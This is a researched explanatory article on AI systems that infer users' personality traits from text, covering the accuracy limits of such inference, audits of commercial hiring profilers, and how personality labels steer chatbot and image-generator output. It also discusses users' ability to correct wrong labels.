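Personality types add little predictive accuracy to trait scores. Scientific American's *Personality Tests Aren't All the Same. Some Work Better Than Others* describes a study that used personality tests to predict 37 facts about people's lives. An MBTI-style test did better than astrological signs, which had no predictive accuracy, but adding its results to Big Five scores did not improve the predictions. Part of its disadvantage is that the MBTI does not measure neuroticism. Clearer Thinking found that the Big Five lost a lot of accuracy without that trait.

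The data may explain why software sometimes appears to recognise types better than traits. In *Text speaks louder*, Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025) examined a widely used collection of posts by 8,600 members of an online personality forum. The members knew their types and often discussed them, so a program could identify a member's type by looking for "INTJ" in the text. To test for this, the researchers hid every mention of a type, 1.6% of the words, and compared the results with those from a copy with the same share of words hidden at random. They conclude that the collection has serious biases and that its high accuracy figures are not comparable with those for the Big Five.

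Its types are also very unevenly represented, so a program can look accurate by always guessing the commonest letters.

### What one conversation samples

The calculations so far have treated each person's score as fixed, but people's behavior varies around their average. The psychologist William Fleeson measured this variation by asking people several times a day how they were acting at that moment. Over a few weeks, the typical person's behavior ranged from quiet to outgoing and from careful to careless. Yet people's averages were very stable and differed reliably from one person to another.

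Whole Trait Theory, which grew out of this work, therefore describes a trait as the full distribution of a person's momentary states. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) explains that goals, the situation and the other person systematically shift these states. An extravert may be sociable among friends but mainly assertive, or even aggressive, in a negotiation.

This limits what any system can learn from one conversation. Suppose people vary as much from moment to moment as their averages differ from one another. If software could read a person's current state perfectly on *n* randomly chosen occasions, the average of its readings would correlate with the trait at

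√(*n* / (*n* + 1))

For a single occasion, this is 0.71, so by the agreement formula even a perfect reader of states would label only 75% of people correctly. Four occasions would raise the figure to 85%, and ten to 90%.

But people do not talk to chatbots on randomly chosen occasions. Someone who opens a chatbot only when her code stops working will seem frustrated in every conversation, and averaging a hundred of them will give a precise estimate only of how she acts in that situation. Besides mood, the task and the person's role affect how someone writes. A nurse's handover notes are orderly because the job requires it, so they provide little evidence of how orderly he is at home.

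Han and colleagues instructed language-model chatbots to be high or low in a given trait, had them talk in four situations, and asked another model to rate their personalities. The differences between high and low were clearest in small talk and a joint planning task, and weaker in a negotiation and when comforting someone. The ratings therefore depended on the situation even though the researchers knew the intended personality, although results from chatbots may not apply to people.

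The words a user types may not be about the user. Suppose Farid is helping a neighbour who speaks little English write to her landlord. He types, "I'm frightened of losing the flat. I forgot to answer your letters and now I can't find the contract." The chatbot improves the letter and, in the background, scores Farid high on neuroticism and low on conscientiousness, although he has spent the evening patiently sorting out his neighbour's paperwork.

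More letters would make the system more confident in its mistake. Under AI YOU's updating rule, three such letters, each with a variance of 0.20, would reduce a starting variance of 0.20 to 0.05. The system's stated typical error would halve, from 0.45 to 0.22, while its estimate moved towards the neighbour's personality. A developer can tell the software to ignore text that users write for other people, but nothing in Farid's message shows that he is writing for someone else, so the system would have to ask him.

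### Wrong labels in hiring

A wrong label does Farid little harm if it only changes the tone of a reply, but in hiring it can keep someone from getting a job. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) audited two commercial systems, Humantic AI and Crystal, that infer applicants' personalities from their CVs or online profiles. Both score people on the four DiSC traits (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness), and Humantic AI also gives Big Five scores.

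The researchers collected CVs and links to online profiles from 94 people and ran them through the systems between November 2020 and September 2021. They changed one thing at a time and checked whether the scores stayed the same. For decisions about individuals, they set the minimum correlation at 0.90, a standard from a psychometrics textbook, and the desirable level at 0.95.

| What changed | System | Correlation between the two sets of scores |
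|---|---|---|
| Same CV as PDF or plain text | Crystal | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Same CV as PDF or Word file | Humantic AI | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Same CV with a LinkedIn link added | Humantic AI | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| CV or LinkedIn profile | Crystal | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 9 months later | Humantic AI | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| LinkedIn profile 8 to 10 months later | Crystal | 0.53 to 0.87 |

Changing a CV from PDF to plain text, which has nothing to do with personality, would move about one applicant in five from one half of Crystal's dominance scale to the other. This estimate uses Crystal's lowest correlation between the two formats, and it is rough because some of Crystal's scores fell into separate clusters instead of a bell curve.

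The difference between a CV and a LinkedIn profile is larger. Suppose an employer ranks 100 applicants by the dominance scores Crystal gives their CVs and interviews the top 25. The correlation between CV and LinkedIn scores is 0.23, so only about nine of those 25 would also be in the top 25 if Crystal had scored their LinkedIn profiles instead. Chance would give about six. Both companies let employers compare scores from the two sources directly.

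Some of the table's figures have other possible explanations. People may have edited their LinkedIn profiles over the months, and Humantic AI scored the CVs with and without links about four months apart. But its scores for identical CVs changed very little over 31 days, so the delay is unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.08.

The audit also found real cases of the mistake in Farid's example. When a CV contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI connected the two and used the LinkedIn profile whenever it saw that address again, even on an otherwise blank page. When one participant listed contact details for references, the system linked a reference's email address to the participant's profile. It also linked a pop star to a software engineer of the same name.

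Crystal advertised 80% accuracy, and Humantic AI 80% to 100%, but neither explained how it had measured this. If 80% accuracy meant placing 80% of people in the correct half of a scale, a tool's scores would need to correlate at about 0.81 with the correct scores. Crystal's scores from two descriptions of the same person correlated at 0.53 at best.

Rhea and colleagues did not test whether anyone lost a job because of these scores, and the systems may have changed since 2021. Crystal also gave identical scores for the same text a month later, although repeatable scores are not necessarily valid. The publishers of the underlying tests advise against this use. The DiSC website does not recommend using its scores to screen applicants, and The Myers-Briggs Company says the MBTI is not for hiring.

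### Chatbot interviews and human interviewers

Interviews give software better material than CVs because employers can ask about relevant behaviour. For *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot interview 130 students and 88 working adults in the United States, asking 15 questions about how they had acted in particular situations. Three trained people and Meta's language model Llama 3.1 then rated the typed answers.

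The answers averaged 48 words per question. In an earlier Swiss study, 203 people who answered human interviewers aloud averaged 166. The groups differed in other ways too, and people generally say more than they type. The chatbot also asked no follow-up questions, so it could not prompt people who gave one-sentence answers to say more.

Llama's ratings agreed well with the human raters', with average correlations of 0.68 for students and 0.73 for working adults. But both could still be wrong. Among working adults, the human ratings of conscientiousness were almost unrelated to people's ratings of themselves. The methods also separated the traits poorly. Scores for different traits from the same method were more alike than scores for the same trait from different methods. An applicant who gives one impressive answer may therefore get good scores on every trait.

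Llama's agreeableness scores from the chatbot interviews helped predict how often people did extra things for their colleagues or employer. The scores explained 4% of the variation among students and 8% among working adults, beyond what a questionnaire could explain. No score improved the prediction of job performance. People reported all these outcomes themselves. The researchers also ran 30 analyses for each group, so a few of the positive results may be due to chance.

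Supporters of automated interviews can reply that human interviewers also misjudge people. Sylvara and colleagues collected the evidence for this from earlier studies. The last column of the table shows how often a high-or-low label would be right, calculated from the correlations with the agreement formula.

| Who judged personality | Correlation with self-report | Right labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained interviewers, face to face | 0.18 to 0.45 | 56% to 65% |
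| Software scoring video interviews | 0.07 to 0.29 | 52% to 59% |
| People reading students' chatbot interviews | 0.14 to 0.35 | 54% to 61% |
| People reading working adults' chatbot interviews | 0 to 0.36 | 50% to 62% |

The reply is largely correct. Two trained interviewers who spend half an hour with an applicant do no better than GPT-4 did with 15 chat messages, although the studies used different questions and people. Some of the disagreement may also come from people describing themselves too favorably in self-reports.

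However, a program repeats the same errors for every employer that uses it, while interviewers' errors vary. Suppose an applicant has a 40% chance of being wrongly rejected as "unreliable" each time she applies for a job. If she applies to five employers whose interviewers make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject her is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If all five use the same program on the same answers, the chance is 40%. She can also tell an interviewer that he has misunderstood her, but she may never learn how the program classified her.

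### Labels that sound like diagnoses

Some wrong labels do more damage than others. Bhandarkar and colleagues also tested models on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Psychologists measure these as traits that everyone has to some degree, but outside psychology the words sound like diagnoses or insults.

In one example, ChatGPT rated an essay writer high in narcissism while the human evaluation was low. It based the rating on a sentence that most readers would take as gratitude. The low score may come from a questionnaire, because the paper describes no panel of human raters and elsewhere calls it the writer's actual score. In other essays, ChatGPT treated a daughter's sympathy for her grieving father as evidence on "lack of empathy", and a wish to help young people avoid eating disorders as a sign of grandiosity.

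The models' typical error for psychopathy was more than two points on a five-point scale. The smaller models also changed about 40% of their high-or-low decisions on a sample of 100 essays when the prompt listed the Big Five traits in a different order.

False labels are especially common when a trait is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users are highly narcissistic and that software classifies 80% of people correctly in both groups. It will label 40 of the 50 as highly narcissistic, but also 190 of the other 950. Only 17% of the 230 people given the label will actually be highly narcissistic.

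Errors on neuroticism can run in opposite directions, depending on the text. In the essays, GPT-4o recognised 94% of the writers in the high group but only 12% of those in the low group, so it labelled most of the calm writers neurotic. In Peters and colleagues' chats, GPT-4 underestimated neuroticism. Essays about whatever comes to mind tend to contain worries, while requests for help with a task often contain none, so a model could label the same user "neurotic" in a diary app and "emotionally stable" in a spreadsheet.

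Developers sometimes choose milder words. Humantic AI reverses the neuroticism scale and calls it "Emotional Stability", although a low score may look just as bad to an employer. But it calls the C in DiSC "Calculativeness" instead of "Conscientiousness", perhaps to avoid confusion with the Big Five trait. Both words can refer to the same score, but an applicant would much prefer the second.

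## How a personality label steers the generator

Developers have to translate a label such as "introverted" into colours, words and a tone of voice. They do this in five main ways: with a fixed table, a sentence in the prompt, notes that the system adds to later prompts, a set of behaviour rules, or a change to the probabilities of the words the model writes. Ruth's case shows how these methods differ. A travel chatbot labelled her "introverted, organised" because she wanted a weekend without crowds, but she was a sociable person worn out by a trade fair.

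### A fixed table

The simplest mapping is a table with one row per label. The system looks up "introverted", finds a description such as "soft colours, empty landscapes" and passes those words to the generator. The Empathic AI Painter chose its painting styles this way. The same label always leads to the same style, and anyone who can see the table can check which style that is.

Because the table keeps the sharp boundaries between labels, Ruth might get an empty beach at an extraversion score of 2.9 and a street festival at 3.1. A graded table makes the change more gradual. *Trait Collapse in Text-to-Image Generation* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 150 visual cues for the high and low ends of the Big Five traits, and makes more of them available as a score becomes more extreme. On the paper's scale from 1 to 7, an extraversion score of 3 or below allows cues for face, gaze and posture,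 such as a closed mouth. A score of 2 or below adds plain clothes in dark colours, and a score of 1 adds a setting such as a quiet corner.

### A sentence in the prompt

With a language model, a developer can write "The user is introverted and organised" into the prompt instead of using the table. Associations from the model's training then determine what this means for a hotel or a tax form. But the developer never sees this mapping, and it may change whenever the company replaces the model.

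The prompt can also contain questionnaire answers instead of a label. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) prompts a model to predict how aesthetic a particular person will find an image. The prompt includes the person's ratings for descriptions such as "Reserved, quiet", so scores don't have to be split into high and low. However, it also includes age, gender and nationality, and the model may rely on its associations with those groups.

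Another problem is that models tend to use whatever the prompt contains, relevant or not. Shin, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, gave four language models, including GPT-4.1, short descriptions of a character to play. They then scored the replies for irrelevant or excessive facts about that character.

| Facts in the prompt | Score when a fact fits the topic | Score when none fits |
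|---|---|---|
| None | 0.666 | 0.598 |
| Only those that fit the topic | 0.753 | – |
| All | 0.859 | 0.898 |

The scores in the first row show that the measure is noisy, because the model was given no facts to overuse. The differences between rows are more informative. The facts described the chatbot's own character, but the same pattern appeared when the prompt also described the other speaker. So if Ruth asks for a packing list, the reply might include a remark about how much she will enjoy her quiet evenings.

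Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Llama 3.1's score only slightly, from 0.917 to 0.867. Shin and colleagues lowered it further, to 0.743, by changing the model's activations. They averaged the difference between its activations for prompts with all the facts and prompts with only the fitting ones, then subtracted a multiple of that average when the model read a new prompt. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a closed model does not have.

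### Stored notes

Chatbot memory usually reaches the generator through the prompt as well, so the model may overuse saved notes in the same way. The problem gets worse as the notes age. Ruth wanted no crowds that weekend when she wrote her message, but a note recording her as "introverted" leaves out both the date and the reason.

A developer can therefore save the remark with its date instead of the label, and add a note only when it is relevant to the current topic. The results in the table support the second precaution, since models given only relevant facts overused them less.

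### Rules for tone, pace and warmth

A third group of systems has written rules for how to behave towards each kind of user. One example is an emotional-support chatbot built on GPT-4, which its developers presented in August 2026. After every message from the user, it goes through these steps:

1. **Detect the traits.** Five detectors, one per trait, read the conversation so far. Each marks its trait as high, low or unknown, and chooses high or low only if its confidence passes a threshold.
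2. **Look up the rules.** The system collects the rule for every trait that it has marked high or low.
3. **Settle conflicts.** If one rule calls for reassurance and another for stimulation, reassurance has priority.
4. **Write the reply.** The system adds the rules to the chatbot's ordinary instructions.

| Trait | Rule for a high score | Rule for a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | invite exploration and novelty | keep to familiar topics |
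| Conscientiousness | give organised, structured guidance | be flexible and spontaneous |
| Extraversion | use an energetic, sociable tone | be calm and leave room to reflect |
| Agreeableness | be warm and collaborative | be neutral and matter-of-fact |
| Neuroticism | offer extra comfort, acknowledge worries | affirm stability and confidence |

The rules draw on the Zurich Model of Social Motivation, a theory about people's needs for security, stimulation and closeness. The developers linked these needs to the Big Five themselves, and a co-author trained in psychology checked the links for plausibility. Some rules could do harm if the system misjudges someone's personality. For example, a person who writes curtly because she is in distress may seem disagreeable, and the chatbot would then respond less warmly.

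The developers tested the system in 20 simulated sessions of six exchanges each. Half the sessions used the adaptive chatbot, and the other half used a supportive chatbot without detectors or rules. GPT-4 also played the users. Each user was at the same end of the scale on all five traits, with emotional stability counted as the high end of neuroticism. Another version of GPT-4 judged the replies.

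| Measure | Ordinary chatbot | Adaptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Profile as a whole judged correct | – | 59 of 60 turns (98.3%) |
| Single traits correct | – | 83.3% |
| User's personality needs judged met | 5 of 60 turns (8.3%) | 60 of 60 turns (100%) |

The first figure overstates how accurate the detection was. The system got conscientiousness right on only 65% of turns, so it can't have got all five traits right more often than that. The judge must have accepted profiles that left some traits unknown. These errors were at least cautious, since the detectors left 16% of individual traits unknown and put only 0.7% at the wrong end.

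### What simulated users and a model judge can show

A simulation like this can show that the parts work together. The detectors' results reached the rules, and the rules changed the replies enough for another model to detect the difference. Simulation is also a safe way to find faults before people in distress use the system.

This result is much weaker evidence of how well the detectors would work with real people. A language model instructed to be low on every trait can show this in each message, but such people are rare. If the traits were independent, only about one person in 10,000 would score more than one standard deviation above average on all five (0.16⁵ ≈ 0.0001). When the developers tried profiles that mixed high and low traits, accuracy for single traits fell to 58.1%, and the detectors left 41.1% unknown.

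The simulation also cannot show that users would feel better supported. The judge saw the user's profile and decided whether each reply met the needs of that personality. A chatbot that follows rules for the profile will do better on this measure than one without them. The rise from 8.3% to 100% is therefore mainly evidence that the chatbot followed its rules.

To check for bias in the judging, the developers had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from another company, rescore the replies without being shown the profiles or told which chatbot had written each reply. Its scores still favored the adaptive chatbot, although they often differed from the first judge's on individual replies. The preference was weaker but still present when both chatbots answered identical messages from users with mixed profiles.

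An especially useful further test would be to shuffle the rules, so that introverts get the energetic tone and anxious people get the novelty. If the judges still preferred the adaptive chatbot, its advantage would come from having a definite style, whether or not that style suited the user. The developers list this test as future work, along with a study of real people.

### Changing the word probabilities

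A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and then choosing one. Decoding-time control changes this choice while the model writes. *Multi-Personality Generation of LLMs at Decoding-time* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines an ordinary language model with one additional model for each personality attribute, trained beforehand to favour that attribute.

The ordinary model proposes a few words at a time. For each trait model, the system calculates how much more likely that model is to write those words:

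rᵢ = probability under trait model *i* / probability under the ordinary model

It then combines the ratios, using weights that add up to 1:

score = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + …

The system accepts the words with a probability of score / M, or always if the score exceeds M. M is an estimate of the highest possible score, based on recent scores. If the system rejects the words, it tries to keep a shorter part of them. If that fails, it continues with a single word.

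Suppose the travel chatbot gives "introverted" a weight of 0.6 and "organised" a weight of 0.4, and that M is 2.

| Proposed words | Ratio, introverted | Ratio, organised | Score | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cabin by a lake | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.60 | 80% |
| a big street party | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 22% |

Multiplying the score by the ordinary model's probability cancels the denominators and leaves α₁p₁ + α₂p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the trait models' own probabilities. If we ignore the shortcuts for rejected words, the system therefore writes as if 60% of the passages came from the introverted model and 40% from the organised model, and a single passage need not express both traits.

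Chen and colleagues start their derivation from a formula that implies multiplying the ratios, not adding them. With equal weights and ratios of 4 and 0.1, the sum gives 2.05, while the product, √(4 × 0.1), gives only 0.63. Adding can therefore give a high score to a word that one trait model favors but the other would almost never generate.

In tests on imitating MBTI types and playing roles, the method improved on earlier ones by up to 16% to 18%. These tests measured the personality the model displayed, not how well it suited a user. The method also needs a trained model for every attribute, though eight models, one for each MBTI letter, would be enough for all 16 types. For Ruth, the main drawback is that the steering would be hard to notice, because neither the prompt nor the reply would mention introversion and the text would only be a little more subdued.

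### Whether the picture shows the trait

All these methods assume that the generator can express a trait once it is given the label. Tong and colleagues found that image generators often can't. They tested seven of them on 213 scenes from illustrated stories in which each main character had a Big Five profile. One version of the prompt described only the scene and the character's appearance. A second added trait labels, a third added both labels and the scene's emotion, and a fourth replaced the labels with visible details from the list of 150 cues.

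GPT-4o then looked at each image and rated the character's traits from 1 to 7. To compare these ratings with the intended profile, the researchers subtracted 4, the middle of the scale, from every number and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A result of 1 means that the traits point in the same direction, and −1 means the opposite direction. Suppose a character should have an extraversion of 2 and a 4 on everything else, but the image suggests an extraversion of 3 and an agreeableness of 5. The lists are then (0, 0, −2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1, 0), and the score is

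2 / (2 × √2) ≈ 0.71

Labels alone made little difference. For the five openly available generators, nine out of ten comparisons showed no significant improvement from adding labels or labels and emotions. With labels, the score of one older generator, SDXL, even fell by 0.054. Visible details worked better, especially in generators that handle language well:

| Generator | No personality information | Visible details |
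|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.446 | 0.467 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.464 | 0.522 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.518 | 0.633 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.538 | 0.648 |
| Nano Banana | 0.542 | 0.638 |

The largest gain was 22.1%, for Qwen-Image-2512. Tong and colleagues call the underlying failure "trait collapse", in which a character keeps the same face from scene to scene but loses the behaviour that fits the profile. The emotion of a scene often overrides the trait, so a curious character in a tense scene, for example, may just look anxious.

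The researchers did not test labels alone in GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana, because these services rewrite prompts internally. The word "introverted" might work better there. Another concern is that GPT-4o both selected the visible details and rated the images. Ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not used to select the details, also showed gains in the three generators rechecked, although the gain for SDXL was not significant. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.61. Its instructions discouraged a middle rating, which pushed it to assign a trait even to an uninformative picture.

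The word "introverted" may not change Ruth's holiday picture, but "dim light, a single chair" will change it a great deal. A better mapping from labels to visual details therefore makes the label show more clearly in the picture, even when the label is wrong.

### What an introvert is supposed to look like

Tong and colleagues list an averted gaze, crossed arms, a body turned away from the viewer, dark colours and a solitary corner as visual cues for introversion. They asked 18 people with graduate training in psychology to match each cue to one of ten trait ends. For the introversion cues, the raters chose introversion 68.8% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. This shows that the raters associate these cues with introversion, but not that introverts look like this.

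The list for high neuroticism also includes a downward gaze and dark colours, and the list for low agreeableness includes crossed arms. A portrait of Ruth as an introvert could therefore easily make her look worried or hostile. Tong and colleagues warn that such mappings may reinforce stereotypes, and they left out physical features associated with demographic groups.

Without a list, the model fills in the details itself. Many image systems have a language model expand a short prompt before the image generator receives it. In an example from *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), "an accountant" became a long description with a cluttered desk, calculators, a leather-bound ledger and a focused expression. The study found that such expansions can also add demographic stereotypes. "An introvert" might become a pale young man with glasses and a book.

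The same happens in text. Cheng, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Exploring Personality-Aware Interactions in Salesperson Dialogue Agents*, gave ChatGPT a list of extraverted tendencies and asked for characters who had them. One result was Mia Gomez, a 27-year-old event planner who loves art galleries and dancing at local clubs. A retired farmer who talks to everyone at the market is also an extravert, but a system that bases its recommendations for extraverts on characters like Mia will suggest evenings out that don't suit him.

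Correcting the prompt may not remove a stereotype from the output. *ViSAGe* (2024) calls image models' tendency to return to a stereotype, even when the prompt describes a person differently, "stereotypical pull." The study covered 135 identity groups and older models, so it is only indirect evidence about personality.

### Personality and taste in art

A picture can also suit someone without depicting their personality, if people with the same traits like similar art. The evidence is strongest for openness. In *Who art thou?* (Chamorro-Premuzic, Reimers and colleagues, 2009), 91,692 people rated 24 paintings and completed a Big Five questionnaire. According to Scientific American's *You Are What You Like*, only openness had a strong and consistent link with taste, and open people more often enjoyed Cubist, Renaissance and Japanese pictures.

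Knowing that someone is open is little help in choosing a style, because open people seem to like more kinds of art in general. Earlier research summarised in *Evaluating Abstract Art* linked openness to liking abstract, pop and representational art. It also linked neuroticism to liking abstract and pop art, and conscientiousness to liking representational paintings, which would be more useful to a developer if the links were strong. But *Subjective norms of paintings*, from July 2026, found only modest links between personality and how people rate paintings, and concluded that experience with art matters more. In *But Is It really Art?*, open people were more likely to call an image art, but no personality measure was significantly related to liking it.

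Parikh (2020), in *Predicting A Creator's Preferences In, and From, Interactive Generative Art*, tested the idea on computer-generated patterns. 311 people chose between pairs of patterns and answered 12 other questions, such as whether they were introverts or extraverts and whether they preferred wine or beer. These answers predicted their choices of patterns no better than chance, while their other choices of patterns did so with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The study covered only one kind of art and measured introversion with a single question, but it suggests that asking people about pictures is a better way to learn which pictures they like than asking about their personality.

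Newer systems model individual taste. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes a system that interviews people about their taste and models it from image features. It predicted their ratings better than every other method in the comparison, including other people's guesses. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) uses training data containing 50,222 ratings of AI-generated images from 156 users. That is about 322 ratings each, far more than most people would give for one portrait.

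Stories may offer more room than pictures for tailoring to personality. In a survey of 9,201 people, Dubourg et al. (2026) found that traits predicted which features people prefer in fiction, and the overall pattern held in 22 of 23 countries. But a pattern that is reliable across thousands of people may be too weak to use when choosing a story for one person.

### Uses in art, sales and chatbots

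Artists and companies already use personality labels to generate content, without waiting for stronger evidence. *Personality Tag* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive artwork that turns an MBTI type into a picture people can use to introduce themselves. It uses style transfer, which gives one image the look of another. Eleven of 12 test users thought the pictures partly reflected their personality. As with the painter's portraits, this means little without a comparison, such as a picture made for a different type. The picture may still work as an icebreaker even if it is wrong, because the owner can explain why.

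Sales software profiles a potential customer for the seller, often from public information, and drafts a message in the style that is supposed to suit that profile. The customer sees only the message. The profile can depend heavily on its source. In the hiring audit described earlier, Crystal's scores for a person's CV often differed from those for the same person's LinkedIn profile, so the same customer might get a lively pitch or a restrained one depending on which source the software used.

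Cheng and colleagues studied whether customers' personalities affect automated selling. Their sales chatbot held 400 conversations with simulated customers, each based on one MBTI letter. It succeeded most often with extraverts (82.7%) and least often with judging types (62.1%). With about 50 conversations per letter, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 4 to 38 percentage points, and it does not account for these being the highest and lowest of eight results. The simulation itself may have produced the difference, since the description of extraverts included "Act before thinking it through", which would make any customer easier to sell to.

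OpenAI has given personality-like labels to a much larger audience. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's attempt at Spotify Wrapped is more embarrassing than any song list* reports that OpenAI's summary of users' chats in 2025 included a poem, an award and a "personality archetype". The article's writer was labeled "the Navigator". eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts Personalized Year-in-Review ChatGPT Experience for Users* reports that the archetype was based on usage patterns. These patterns show what people use a chatbot for, which may have little to do with their lasting traits.

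OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes the summary as optional. Saved memories and chat history had to be switched on, and users can view, update or delete individual memories. The page explains how to delete the finished summary but not how to correct an archetype.

### One wrong label and a chance to correct it

Ruth's label shows why correction matters. The chatbot made one mistake, when it took her wish for a quiet weekend as a lasting trait. Every mapping then carries that mistake into something she receives:

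| Mapping | What Ruth gets |
|---|---|
| Fixed table | an empty beach on the cover of her travel plan |
| Sentence in the prompt | quiet restaurants, even for a birthday with friends |
| Behaviour rules | a calm, low-key tone when she wants to share good news |
| Word probabilities | fewer suggestions that involve other people |
| Stored note | a subdued speech for her sister's wedding |

Each mapping worked as its developer intended, so checking the table or the rules would reveal no fault. Regenerating the speech would not help, because the new version would start from the same label. Ruth might ask for something livelier and get it, but the next text would be subdued again. She might also conclude that the chatbot is bad at speeches.

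Now suppose the chatbot shows Ruth this line before it writes: "Introverted, because you asked for a weekend without crowds." She can see the mistake and its cause. If she deletes the label or changes it to "wanted quiet after a trade fair", she corrects everything that depends on it at once. She doesn't need to know anything about prompts or probabilities.

A system can also let people choose between several interpretations. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot on GPT-4o that first asks about a user's worries at work. It then offers five fictional characters with a similar worry, and the user picks which one it will play. The system does not specify any trait the user has not revealed. Among the 170 people in the analysis, those who used this chatbot reported more rapport than those who talked to one without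 a character. But only the first group chose a character, so the study cannot separate the effect of choosing from the effect of a good match.

People will not catch every error. Suppose that 35% of labels are wrong, as with the best of Peters and colleagues' three chatbots. If 60% of the people with a wrong label correct it, and 10% of those with a right label change it to a wrong one, the share of wrong labels falls to

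0.35 × 0.4 + 0.65 × 0.1 ≈ 0.21

The correction also has to last. If the chatbot infers "introverted" again each time Ruth is tired and asks for a quiet hotel, she will have to keep correcting it.

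## What personality-fitted content does to the person who receives it

Ruth can correct a wrong label only if she notices the error. People often don't notice, because they readily accept personality descriptions that would fit almost anyone.

### Why a description feels accurate

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published a classroom experiment in which he gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them a personal sketch supposedly based on the results. Every student actually got the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book. Among other things, the statements described the reader as having a great need to be liked and admired, and as sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. Before the students learned of the trick, they rated on a scale from 0 to 5 how well the sketch described them, and the average was 4.26.

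Psychologists call this the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect. Such statements are true of most people, and many cover both ends of a trait. Readers then remember an occasion that fits and take it as evidence.

A user who reads a chatbot's description and says "that is so me" therefore provides little evidence that it is right. Suppose that 65% of a chatbot's labels are right, that 90% of people accept a right label, and that 80% accept a wrong one. Among the labels people accept, the share that is right is

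(0.65 × 0.9) / (0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.8) ≈ 0.68

The user's approval raises the chance that the label is right only from 65% to 68%. If people accepted only 20% of wrong labels, the chance would rise to 89%. A bare "introverted" is easier to reject than Forer's sketch, which says the person is also extroverted at times. But chatbots usually present a label in a friendly paragraph, with qualifications that make it harder to disagree with.

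In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini to describe each student's personality from the conversations. The students mostly rated the descriptions as somewhat or very accurate. The models did less well with political views, which they declined to guess far more often. Jain and colleagues suggest that everyday questions reveal more about personality than about politics.

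The Forer effect offers another explanation. "You try to keep the peace but can stand your ground" suits nearly everybody, whereas "you want lower taxes" is clearly true or false of a given person. Separating the two explanations would have required the students to rate a description written for someone else as well.

### Whether a label changes how people see themselves

A person who accepts a label may start to act in line with it. Summers, Smith and Reczek tested a related idea with online advertising in *An Audience of One* (2016). People who believed that a company had picked an ad for them because of their browsing came to see themselves as more like the customer the ad implied, for instance as more environmentally conscious. This change in self-image made them more interested in the product. The change occurred only when the implied label roughly matched their past behavior.

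By that logic, a chatbot is most likely to change the self-image of someone whose label is nearly right. A person who enjoys company about as often as solitude might read "introverted", remember the evenings they spent alone, and turn down the next invitation. Ruth, who knows she is sociable, would probably just be annoyed. These are guesses, because the advertising experiments dealt with tastes and values that people inferred from an ad, and a chatbot that openly assigns a trait might have a stronger effect or provoke more resistance.

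If labels change how people see themselves, they also make accuracy harder to measure. Someone who is told she is introverted may then describe herself on a questionnaire as quieter than she otherwise would. The software would appear more accurate because its label had influenced her answers. Researchers can avoid this by having people complete the questionnaire before they see a label.

### Five days of personalised advice

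There is less evidence on chatbots. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, Google DeepMind, September 2026) measured one aspect of self-image, people's confidence that they can cope with difficulties, and found no change. The study provides more evidence about how people treat a chatbot that has information about them.

The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned them to three versions:

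- **No personalisation.** The chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next.
- **Memory.** The chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- **Survey.** The chatbot received a description of the person that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire, which covered psychological scales, life events and hobbies.

The table shows how much the two personalised groups differed from the first group, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

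| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the chatbot knew them and adapted to them | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Willingness to follow its advice, first day | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Accepting its plausible suggestions in a final task | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Closeness to the chatbot, average over the five days | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Finding the chatbot creepy | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Confidence in coping with difficulties | −0.09 | 0.00 |

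People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness rose day by day in all three groups, as did ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness. A developer who tested only a personalised version would have seen these increases and might have credited them to the personalisation.

The drop in willingness to follow advice is harder to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot already seems to know them. However, the memory version had no memories on the first day, only instructions to personalise, and the drop was almost as large. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of those instructions may be responsible. In the survey group, about half of the gap had closed by the fifth day.

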